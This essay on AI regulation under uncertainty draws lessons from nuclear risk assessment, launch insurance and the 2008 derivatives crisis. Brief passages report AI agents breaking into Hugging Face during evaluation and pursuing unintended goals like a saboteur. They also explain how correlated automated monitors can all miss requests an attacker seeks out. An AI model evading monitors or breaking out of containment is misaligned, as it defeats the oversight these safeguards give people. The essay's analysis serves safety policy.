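In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits maximin. He argues that most AI experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe, and that regulating now is better than waiting for precise figures. He called California's SB 1047, a bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of frontier AI, a small step in the right direction. The governor later vetoed it.

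Tokson was answering *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that forecasters of human extinction from AI are guessing because they have neither a record of similar events nor a theory, whereas astronomers can estimate the frequency of huge asteroid strikes from thousands of small ones and some physics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38%.

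A good track record does not show whose estimate of a rare catastrophe to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is identical except that he never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate one-in-a-million dangers 10,000-fold and still have an excellent record.

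Tokson replies that human extinction caused by AI would consist of three steps that each have precedents. AI systems already beat people at chess and Go, some have pursued goals that their developers did not intend, and humans and invasive animals have driven many less capable species extinct. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. But if they could say only that each probability was between 10% and 90%, the product would lie anywhere between 0.1% and 73%, which hardly narrows the disagreement.

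Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing than Tokson about the probability estimates, but this does not defeat maximin. If nobody can give a reliable probability, Rawls's first condition for using maximin holds. Tokson weakens his case by defending the estimates, since a regulator with good estimates could use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He only needs to show that the threat is realistic, and his precedents are much better evidence for that than for a specific probability.

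Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection is that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He is probably right about the principle as they state it, but the people who would lose access to open models could still fairly say they have a lot to lose.

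*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell 2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, accepts that AI's effects are uncertain but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Tokson's. Howell argues that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She therefore wants governments to write rules for particular uses of AI and arrange redress and insurance for people who are hurt. For example, a hospital that used AI to read X-rays would follow rules for that task, and its insurer would compensate a patient whose tumour the system missed.

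This is sensible for ordinary harms but not for a catastrophe that private insurers could not cover. Rules for particular uses could also come too late. In 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them.

Whether AI regulation meets Rawls's condition of having little to lose depends on the policy. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would give up too much to meet the condition. Testing before release meets it because testing would give up very little, but strict maximin still rejects testing. Tests make a catastrophe less likely but still possible, so the worst outcome remains the same, with the cost of the tests added. The rule instead supports a halt, even though a halt fails Rawls's condition.

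Farber's version of the Hurwicz rule can avoid this problem, because it applies α to whole models of the danger rather than to single outcomes. In one of his examples, a model predicts an average harm of $1 billion, another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. If α is one half, the harm counts as $5.5 billion. A test that removed a fifth of the harm under either model would then be worth $1.1 billion. But each model needs its own probabilities, and few models of AI catastrophe have probabilities that their critics would accept.

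### When haste and delay could both be catastrophic

Maximin is easiest to apply when only one option could end in disaster. Tokson treats regulation as the safe choice, but some critics think restricting AI could also lead to catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make society fragile. Attackers could exploit one flaw in every product built on the same model, and few outside researchers would have the access to study its safety. McGinnis's worry about foreign enemies is another example, and a long halt in AI development might also prevent a discovery that would have stopped a pandemic.

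Suppose that haste has a best outcome of 50 and a worst of −100, while delay has a best outcome of 20 and the same worst of −100. Maximin produces a tie. The Hurwicz rule favours haste at every α below 1, because haste has the better best case. Both results would hold even if disaster were 100 times as likely under haste as under delay, because neither rule uses probabilities.

Officials who face this choice still have to compare likelihoods. They may be able to do that without knowing either probability, just as someone can tell which of two bags is heavier without weighing them. They could list the steps by which haste and delay might each lead to disaster, and check which have already happened. They must judge the evidence for both risks by the same standard. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on forecasts asked how the two writers could be so confident that restrictions would increase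 existential risk if the risk was so hard to estimate.

Postponing regulation also carries risk. Circular A-4 advises agencies to consider further research before making a rule when uncertainty strongly affects the result. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that for AI the case for strong intervention may weaken with time. Border closures work best early in a pandemic, when officials know least about the disease, and do little once it has spread.

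Some measures would help under either worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies such as incident reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower protection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that governments should screen orders for synthetic DNA and improve the cyber defences of hospitals and power grids. They think restrictions on the best models would gain only a few months before other developers caught up, though they accept that short delays could give defenders time to prepare. Most of the recommended measures would sacrifice little compared with a halt, and a regulator can support them without deciding who is right about AI.

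The agreement does not extend to open models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing models openly would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. Wiener's point about irreversible mistakes applies because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A regulator who considers loss of control a realistic threat should therefore ask for much stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before one the company can withdraw.

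## Nuclear reactors and rocket launches: pricing accidents with no record

In the 1970s American nuclear regulators had to decide how much evidence of safety to demand from a technology whose worst accident had never happened. By 1975 about 50 large commercial reactors were running in the United States. They had run for a total of about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and none had melted its fuel. This was weak evidence of safety, because even if each reactor had a 1.5% chance of a meltdown every year, the fleet would get through 200 reactor-years without one about 5% of the time.

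The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, therefore asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to calculate the danger. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, wondered whether anyone should attempt this "till we really know how", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Rasmussen's team spent three years on the calculation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

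### Two pumps and a power supply

Rasmussen used a method now known as probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the probability of a rare accident from the probabilities of more common failures. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it.

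A hypothetical reactor cooling system has two pumps that run on one power supply. Either pump can cool the reactor alone. The power supply fails one time in 1,000 when operators need it, and each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. The system fails if the power fails or both pumps do, which happens about 11 times in 10,000.

The event tree places this figure in a sequence of events. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, a burst pipe followed by failed cooling will melt the core about once in 900,000 reactor-years. If the containment building then fails one time in ten, a large release of radioactivity will follow about once in 9 million reactor-years. Engineers can also use the fault tree to decide what to fix. A third pump would hardly help, because the power supply causes about ten in every eleven failures.

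Rasmussen's team traced thousands of such paths. They put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors they expected by 1980. They estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years across all 100 reactors, as often as a meteorite that killed as many. They said their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

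### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that the method was sound but that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. The study had not accounted for operators improvising in an emergency, which made reactors look more dangerous than they were. It had also dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once, and neglecting them makes reactors look safer.

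Their worst example concerned three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. One rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together one time in a trillion. If one rod failure in a hundred involves all three rods, the figure is one in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in 2 million, 500 times as high, and the data gave no reason to prefer either average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They thought analysts with so little data should give a range instead of a single number.

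One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could ever give people high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone could show. If he was right, engineers could use a calculation to decide which part to improve, but not to assure the public that the whole reactor was safe.

The NRC accepted the review. In a January 1979 statement to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

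In a later history also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC historian Thomas Wellock writes that the Three Mile Island accident restored the discredited report's credibility. Rasmussen's team had named small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before the accident that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this finding. Officials missed this published warning partly because the argument over the study had been about its estimate of total risk.

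The accident is weaker evidence about the total itself. If American reactors had run for 500 reactor-years by 1979, Rasmussen's figure implied a 2.5% chance of at least one meltdown, or about 12% at the upper end of his error range. The consultancy Science Applications even concluded, in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, that his estimate was most likely 12 times too high, although it agreed that the error range was far too narrow.

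Regulators also drew evidence from near misses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 NRC study that found 52 significant events at American plants between 1969 and 1979. Three Mile Island was the most serious, followed by a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Analysts can put each event into an event tree and work out how many more failures would have led to a meltdown.

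### How safe is safe enough?

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, which state how much risk a nuclear plant may add to ordinary life. For someone living within a mile, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents, or roughly one in 2 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer caused by the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, or roughly one in 500,000 a year. Because both risks are hard to calculate, the NRC later adopted a simpler benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. If all of the roughly 95 American reactors exactly met that benchmark, there would be almost a 1% chance each year of at least one such accident.

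The goals protect individuals and set no limit on how many people one accident may harm. A yearly risk of one in 2 million for each person could mean that about 4,000 people worldwide die each year in separate accidents, or that there is a one-in-2-million chance each year that a single accident kills everyone. An AI regulator that borrowed the goal would treat these as equally acceptable.

The NRC also needs a dollar value for avoiding radiation exposure. A rem is a unit of dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. The NRC (1995) raised the value of avoiding one person-rem from $1,000 to $2,000. It multiplied a $3 million value of a statistical life by the estimated risk of serious harm from one rem, about one in 1,400, and rounded the result. The NRC (2022) revised the figure to $5,200 in 2014 dollars, based on a $9 million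 value of a statistical life, and set out a method for keeping it current.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that has led to a rewrite of the rules around these figures. It directed the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. The price per person-rem depends on that assumption. If small doses did no harm, exposing millions of people to a little radiation would add nothing to the estimated harm, and measures to prevent it would look less worthwhile.

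In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the 50-year-old principle that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The maximum doses would stay the same, and stricter precautions would apply as workers' doses approached them. In September the NRC proposed a wider overhaul, under which licensing and oversight would rely more on risk estimates (gHale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

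The NRC is narrowing outside review at the same time. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule under which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel that Congress created, will concentrate on novel designs and the issues that matter most for safety. This could be a good use of scarce experts. But someone must first decide that an issue is novel, and the Lewis review shows that outsiders sometimes find problems in calculations that insiders consider settled.

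### The filters that the numbers did not support

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and disabled nearly all its backup generators at once, the kind of common-cause failure that Lewis and colleagues had worried about. Three reactors melted down. Pressure rose inside their containment buildings, and operators struggled to vent it.

The United States had 31 reactors with similar, relatively small containments. In 2012 the NRC ordered their owners to install reliable vents, and its staff then considered whether the vents should have filters. A filter traps most of the radioactive particles but lets the gas escape, so operators can relieve the pressure with much less contamination of the countryside. Filters would cost about $15 million per reactor.

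NRC rules let the agency ignore cost when a measure is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. Any other new requirement for an existing plant must improve safety substantially, and by enough to justify its cost. Filters had trouble passing this test, as an example with invented round numbers shows. Suppose a filter would spare the public 1 million person-rem in an accident that happens once in 50,000 reactor-years. On average, it avoids 20 person-rem a year. At the $2,000 per person-rem the NRC then used, that is worth $40,000 a year, or $1 million over 25 years. The staff's real analysis also counted property damage, but the measurable benefits still fell short of the cost.

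The staff recommended filters anyway. They argued that the small containments left little margin, that estimates of severe accidents were very uncertain, and that operators with a filter would hesitate less before venting. They also noted that several European countries already required filters.

In March 2013 the commissioners declined to order the filters. They required vents that would work during a meltdown and told the staff to study filtering through rulemaking, a slower process with more analysis and public comment. Some commissioners were uneasy about letting qualitative arguments outweigh the numbers, and the commission asked for a separate paper on when the staff could use such arguments. In 2015 it ended the rulemaking without requiring filters. By then further calculations had put the risk of cancer far below the 1986 goal, and plant owners were preparing to pump water into a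 damaged reactor, which would itself trap some of the radioactivity.

The decision followed the NRC's rules, but it depended heavily on the assumed chance of an accident. In the invented example, a filter breaks even if the accident happens once in about 3,300 reactor-years. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years and five large ones had melted down, or about one meltdown per 2,800 reactor-years. This crude record shows how far a calculation and a short history can differ, but it doesn't show that the staff's probability was wrong, because it includes a Soviet design unlike any in America and three of the five meltdowns had one cause. The 1986 goals also left out much of what went wrong in Japan, where the radiation killed nobody quickly but well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

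### Insurance before the first loss

Rasmussen's study had begun partly as advice to Congress about insurance. According to the statement Hendrie sent, the AEC wanted a basis for recommendations on extending the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Before the act, electricity companies had been unwilling to build reactors without liability cover, and insurers had no past losses from which to set a price. A 1957 AEC study supposed that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage.

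The insurers offered $60 million per reactor, the most they could afford to lose. Because they could not measure the risk, they set cautious premiums, put much of the money in reserve, and after ten years returned whatever claims had not used up. The government added $500 million of cover, and the Act capped total liability at $560 million. In the AEC's own worst case, that would have covered less than 10% of the losses, and victims would have had no claim to the rest.

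In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's layer of coverage with a pool that reactor owners pay into only after an accident. Each owner now owes up to about $166 million per reactor if the damage exceeds the first layer of insurance. In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act to 2065.

| | First layer | Second layer | Beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, 1957 | $60 million, private insurers | $500 million, government | No liability |
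| Reactors, current | $500 million, private insurers | About $16 billion, all reactor owners | Congress decides |
| Commercial launches | Up to $500 million, private insurers | $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, government, if Congress votes the money | The launch company |

Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because a company that will never pay for the worst accidents has less reason to prevent them. The pool partly makes up for this by giving every owner a financial interest in how well the others run their plants. Insurers paid about $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident, and the pool has never had to pay. The Act only divides the cost of an accident, so nobody needed to know the chance of a $7 billion accident to cap the insurers' share at $60 million.

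### Rockets and the "maximum probable loss"

The risks of rockets are easier to assess than those of reactors because rockets fail often. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote its launch rules in 2020, three decades of licensed flights had killed no bystanders, but analysts had many explosions to study.

The FAA limits expected casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries among the public, to 0.0001 per launch, or an average of one per 10,000 launches. No individual may face a risk above one in a million per launch. For each stage of a flight, analysts multiply the chance of failure by the area in which debris could hurt someone and by the population density, then add up the results. If a rocket has a one-in-50 chance of failing over land with two people per square kilometre, and its debris endangers 0.001 square kilometres, that stage contributes 0.00004 expected casualties.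 Over land with 20 people per square kilometre, it would contribute 0.0004, which is above the limit, so the company would have to choose another route.

A new rocket has no flight record, so analysts estimate its failure rate from the early flights of comparable rockets and revise the estimate as it flies. After SpaceX's Starship broke up over the Atlantic and Caribbean region on two successive flights in early 2025, the FAA nearly doubled the length of the zone that aircraft had to avoid during the next flight.

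Another FAA rule depends less on such probabilities. It requires a company to protect the public from failures that would have severe consequences, even if they are unlikely. One way is to carry a system that can end the flight. Another is to show that any foreseeable failure would cause few casualties on average if it happened.

A company must buy insurance up to the "maximum probable loss" or $500 million, whichever is less. The maximum probable loss is the largest loss that the FAA considers reasonably likely, excluding harm to the public with a probability below one in 10 million. Since 1988 the law has provided for the government to cover a further layer of losses, now worth well over $3 billion, although Congress has granted this only for limited periods and renewed it several times.

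This cut-off spares launch companies from insuring against every imaginable disaster, and it works because analysts can tell roughly whether an accident falls above or below it. They cannot make that judgment for an AI catastrophe because experts' estimates differ so widely.

### Underwriting a story

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill this gap with fiction. It argues that AI presents a harder problem than Knightian uncertainty, because people cannot even list everything that might go wrong. It also warns against assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

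Carpenter and colleagues want an agency, a non-profit or an insurer to write scenarios about AI, modelled on an exercise that the US government sets for insurers under its terrorism insurance programme. One version of the exercise describes a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. No such attack has happened, but insurers must estimate what it would cost them. In the AI scenario that Carpenter and colleagues give as an example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through subway cars that 5,000 people ride that morning.

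A separate group of underwriters would estimate the probability of each story and the loss if it came true. The agency would combine and publish the estimates, and then write another story. Over time, fewer possible disasters would remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues think the process could also calm exaggerated fears, since a vaguely imagined disaster may look less likely once someone has to spell out each step.

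The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of this, because insurers estimate how much they would lose in an attack but not how likely the attack is. Engineers can estimate how far caesium would drift, but underwriters have no comparable science for how often someone will misuse an AI model. A detailed story may also feel more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less likely. A published account of poisoned subway cars could start the sort of cascade that Kuran and Sunstein describe. Keeping the scenario writers apart from the underwriters, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend, reduces the risk that detail will sway the estimates but does little to prevent a cascade.

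The scenarios would be most useful for estimating losses and finding weak points. For example, if a terrorist needs a laboratory in one scenario, checking laboratories is a possible safeguard, regardless of the scenario's probability.

Existing insurance for AI is much narrower. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has covered companies whose AI products perform worse than promised. Armilla, a Canadian firm, began selling similar policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, audits AI agents before insuring them. Insurers limit how much they can lose on these policies, as they did on early nuclear ones. Several large American insurers asked state regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, and standard wording for such exclusions became available in January 2026. Press reports in October 2025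 put OpenAI's cover for AI risks at up to $300 million, which is less than the owner of a single large nuclear plant must buy.

A government could copy Price-Anderson and make frontier developers share losses above that level. If six companies each owed up to $5 billion, the pool would provide up to $30 billion, almost twice as much as the nuclear one. But it would depend on six firms instead of about 95 reactors, and a disaster serious enough to require the money might also bankrupt the companies that owed it. The pool would be better suited to a large cyberattack than to the catastrophes that worry Wiener.

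### Where the analogy with a reactor fails

A fault tree needs parts that fail in known ways. Engineers can count how often a type of valve sticks because thousands of copies do the same job. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and nobody can yet divide the model into components with their own failure rates.

The safeguards around a model are easier to separate, but they may share a weakness. Suppose three automated monitors each miss one dangerous request in 100. If their errors are independent, all three miss one request in a million. But if they run on the same underlying model, and a tenth of the requests that get past one get past all three, they all miss about one in 1,000. This is the same problem as with the control rods, but it is harder here because an attacker will look for the requests that all three miss.

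The system must also stay the same long enough to study. Lewis and colleagues criticised Rasmussen for examining two reactors in detail and applying the results to 98 others without allowing for the differences. AI developers replace their models within months, so failure rates measured on one model may be a poor guide to the next.

An AI system with an unintended goal may also act more like a saboteur than a faulty pump, by looking for ways around its safeguards. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did something close to this. Rasmussen's study left sabotage out of its totals. A regulator could include sabotage as a branch in an event tree, but its probability would depend on what the system was trying to do and how well it understood its safeguards.

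Event trees are still useful without probabilities. Lewis and colleagues recommended using them to map possible paths to an accident even where data were missing, as long as analysts stated the limits of their knowledge. For AI, the tree might start with a model that pursues the wrong goal, then cover its access to the internet, the monitors that might catch it and the staff who could shut it down. Some of these steps, such as cutting a server's connection, involve ordinary equipment that engineers can test hundreds of times.

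The FAA's rule on severe failures would transfer to AI better than its limit on expected casualties. A regulator could tell a developer to assume that a model will try to break out during testing, and to show how little it could reach if it did. Someone would still have to judge what a capable model might manage, but would not have to estimate how often it will try.

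## US financial regulators and derivatives before the 2008 crisis

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was probably the country's best-insulated regulator when a new kind of financial risk emerged in the 1990s. Its governors had 14-year terms, and the president could not dismiss them over policy. It covered its costs from its own earnings, so it did not depend on Congress for a budget. Alan Greenspan chaired it under four presidents. The Fed's failure to catch the new risk suggests that expertise and insulation are not enough to detect an emerging danger.

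The danger came from derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. People trade some derivatives on public exchanges, where a clearinghouse pays if one side defaults. Over-the-counter derivatives are private contracts, and each side bears the risk that the other will not pay.

Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at a variable rate and worries that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 6% a year on $10 million, and the bank agrees to pay it the variable rate on the same amount. If that rate rises to 8%, the company receives a net $200,000 a year, which covers its extra interest. This contract is a swap, and the $10 million is its notional amount. Neither side hands over the $10 million, so notional amounts are much larger than the money at stake. In 1997 Congress's auditors put the market value of such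 contracts at about 3% of their notional amount.

### A request for information

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is a small independent agency that regulates futures, which are agreements to trade something later at a price set now. In 1993 it exempted many swaps from most of its rules if they were customised deals between sophisticated parties. The notional amount of the main types then rose by 154% between the end of 1994 and mid-1997, to $28.7 trillion. Auditors counted 360 substantial losses among users of derivatives, and one set of losses bankrupted Orange County in California.

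Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC from 1996 to 1999, thought the agency should find out whether its exemptions still made sense. On 7 May 1998 it issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a concept release, which asks for comments before an agency proposes any rule. The release left every existing exemption in force. The agency asked whether dealers should have to hold capital against losses, keep records and report their trades. It also asked whether to loosen some restrictions, and said it had "no preconceived result in mind".

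Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chair Arthur Levitt objected the same day. In their *Joint Statement* (1998), they expressed "grave concerns", questioned the CFTC's authority and offered to pursue legislation.

Their legal worry had some basis. As SEC officials told Congress in June, the CFTC could regulate swaps only if they counted as futures or commodity options. Federal law generally banned privately traded futures unless they had an exemption. If a court ruled that a swap was such a future, a party that had lost money might try to escape the contract. The Treasury Department told Congress that the release had cast "the shadow of regulatory uncertainty" over a thriving market. It also quoted a claim by the dealers' trade association that much of the American swap business had moved abroad.

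In July 1998, Brooksley Born testified that her staff had looked for signs of disruption and found none (*Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*). She strongly opposed a bill that would have required the CFTC to get the Treasury Secretary's approval before even proposing a rule on swaps. She expected the Treasury to refuse every time because it had already said that the CFTC had no authority over swaps.

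Her testimony also quoted a remark Greenspan made on the day of the joint statement. He said that the market had grown during a period of unparalleled prosperity and very small losses, and that nobody would fully know "how vulnerable that whole structure is until we have it really tested".

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, had built up derivatives with a notional amount of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital, according to *Foreword* (Born, 2011). A loss of 0.4% of the notional amount would have wiped out that capital. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by 14 of the firms that had traded with the fund, because it feared that the fund's failure would endanger the financial system. The CFTC was still accepting comments on its release, having extended the deadline to 13 October.

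A few weeks later Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from regulating these contracts further. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversaw the CFTC, asked the heads of the four agencies for a joint study, partly because of the hedge fund's near-collapse. Born left in 1999. The study's findings were unanimous, and in June 2000 the CFTC itself proposed a new exemption. That December the Commodity Futures Modernization Act removed most over-the-counter derivatives from the CFTC's authority and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied to them. By June 2008 the market had grown more than sevenfold, to $672.6 trillion in notional value.

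### AIG's $79 billion

Credit default swaps were the derivatives that did most of the harm. The seller of a swap collects regular payments and promises to compensate the buyer if a borrower defaults. Suppose an investor owns $100 million of mortgage-backed securities and buys this protection. If their market price falls to $70 million, the contract may require the seller to hand over $30 million as collateral, even though no borrower has yet defaulted. A seller with many such contracts can run out of cash long before anyone knows the final losses.

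The insurer American International Group (AIG) sold $79 billion of credit default swaps on risky mortgage securities. It set aside no capital for them and did not hedge them, because its managers believed it would never have to pay. When house prices fell, AIG could not meet demands for collateral. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescuing the whole company.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a ten-member panel that Congress set up in 2009, concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to it. Its majority called the 2000 law "a key turning point". The majority argued that credit default swaps encouraged risky mortgage lending by reassuring investors, and multiplied the losses by letting people place many bets on the same mortgages. In the panic of 2008, nobody could see what firms owed one another.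 Born sat on the commission and voted for its report, so its verdict on the 1998 dispute was not neutral.

Three of the four dissenting commissioners, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), accept in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that officials rescued AIG because they feared its default would bring down the firms that had bought its protection. But they say that derivatives unrelated to credit did not cause the crisis in any meaningful way. They compare the failure of one firm because of another to flu, and the failure of many firms from the same bad bet to food poisoning. The second kind of failure was widespread in 2008, since banks in many countries had bet on housing.

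In *Dissenting Statement*, Wallison (2011) goes further and calls AIG an outlier. Lehman Brothers was a major derivatives dealer, yet he says the commission found no sign that its default on these contracts caused significant losses at any other firm. He blames the crisis on government housing policy, which he says produced 27 million risky mortgages. The other three dissenters think housing policy alone cannot explain the crisis, because Britain, Spain and Ireland had housing bubbles too.

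Wallison's point about Lehman is good evidence against the idea that derivatives spread failure everywhere. It is less informative about AIG, because the government stepped in before AIG could default. The commission's case is strong for credit default swaps but weak for the derivatives market as a whole. Born did not predict a mortgage crisis. The market figures in the CFTC's release covered interest-rate and currency contracts, and she told Congress that the agency had formed no view on new rules. A capital requirement might have forced AIG to set money aside, but nobody can know whether the CFTC would have adopted one or set it high enough.

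### Why the IMF's economists missed it

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the economies of its member countries, had less reason than American officials to defend American policy. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, written for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, Lamdany and Wagner (2011) examined whether the IMF had noticed the growing risks and warned its members between 2004 and 2007. They did not expect it to have predicted the date or size of the crisis, but they found few clear warnings.

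The IMF had largely endorsed the policies and financial practices of the United States and Britain. After the Asian crisis of the late 1990s, it began a regular exercise to identify vulnerable countries, but it left out the advanced economies even though members of its own board and others had asked it to include them. One of its two main publications mentioned some of the risks that later materialised, but only in general terms, with no indication of the scale of the problem and alongside an optimistic overall outlook. The other publication omitted these warnings.

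Lamdany and Wagner blame several things, including groupthink, in which members of a close group settle on one view and stop testing it. They also cite "intellectual capture", meaning that the staff too readily accepted the outlook of the people they were supposed to scrutinise. Most of the staff thought a major crisis in a large, rich economy was unlikely, and they had little incentive to say otherwise. This resembles the silence in Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascades, except that the unchallenged belief here was reassuring.

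Agreement between institutions was also poor evidence that they were right. According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the IMF's views on the United States paralleled the Fed's even after strains in the housing and financial markets were evident. The IMF's agreement therefore added little independent support for the Fed's view.

The IMF's staff accepted the recommendations but disputed part of the diagnosis. In their published response (IMF 2011), they call groupthink "as much a description as an explanation" and say they considered contrary views but wrongly judged the evidence for the mainstream view to be stronger. Most outside financial experts missed the crisis too. The few forecasters the evaluation praised were economists with doctorates from American and British universities, so a more varied staff might not have done better.

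The objection is fair, because anyone can accuse a group of groupthink once it has turned out to be wrong. Lamdany and Wagner did not compare the IMF with similar bodies that encouraged more dissent. But some of their findings don't rely on hindsight. People inside the IMF questioned the exclusion of rich countries at the time, and it continued.

The staff also warned that if the IMF stressed risks more often, it would raise more false alarms and governments would pay less attention. Bureaucrats might list dangers in every report just to protect themselves. Making each warning more specific would remedy this. An estimate of how much banks would lose if house prices fell by 20% would have given governments more to check than a general remark about housing risk.

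### Models, data, lobbying and legal power

Shared assumptions explain more of the crisis than any other factor. Hennessey and colleagues report that many investors thought a large fall in American house prices was unlikely, and that a slump in Nevada would have little to do with one in Florida. These investors overlooked the fact that cheap credit was pushing up prices across the country, much as Rasmussen's team had underrated a common cause of control rod failures. Banks under different regulators in the United States and Europe made the same bet, which is hard to explain by the faults of any one agency.

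The derivatives market was young, and its short record made these assumptions harder to test. Greenspan pointed out in 1998 that derivatives had grown up in good times. He could have taken this as a reason to collect more information, but he backed a ban on new CFTC rules. Some data were missing because officials had chosen not to require them. The CFTC asked that year whether dealers should report their trades, yet a month before Lehman collapsed in 2008, the New York Fed was still asking about the exposures Lehman's derivatives created. The IMF's staff also complained that they could not see banks' hidden exposures or the links between firms.

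Industry influence explains only part of what happened. Financial firms spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying in the decade before the crisis, and people and committees linked to them gave more than $1 billion to election campaigns. But Hennessey and colleagues question how influence in Washington could explain bank failures in Germany, Iceland and Denmark. The Fed also did not depend on campaign money. Greenspan had long believed that self-interested firms would police markets better than officials could, and a rule about lobbying would not have changed his mind. The industry probably had the most influence where it supplied officials with information, as when the Treasury repeated the dealers' claim about business moving abroad.

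Regulators failed on derivatives after 2000 partly because they lacked legal power, but that explains little of their failure on mortgages. A 1994 law let the Fed set standards for mortgage lenders across the country. Lenders, consumer groups and the Fed's own staff reported abuses to it, but it did not act effectively. Scott Alvarez, its general counsel, told the inquiry commission that officials had expected the market to police itself "unless there already is an identified problem". Officials who take this approach will act late on dangers that have not yet caused losses.

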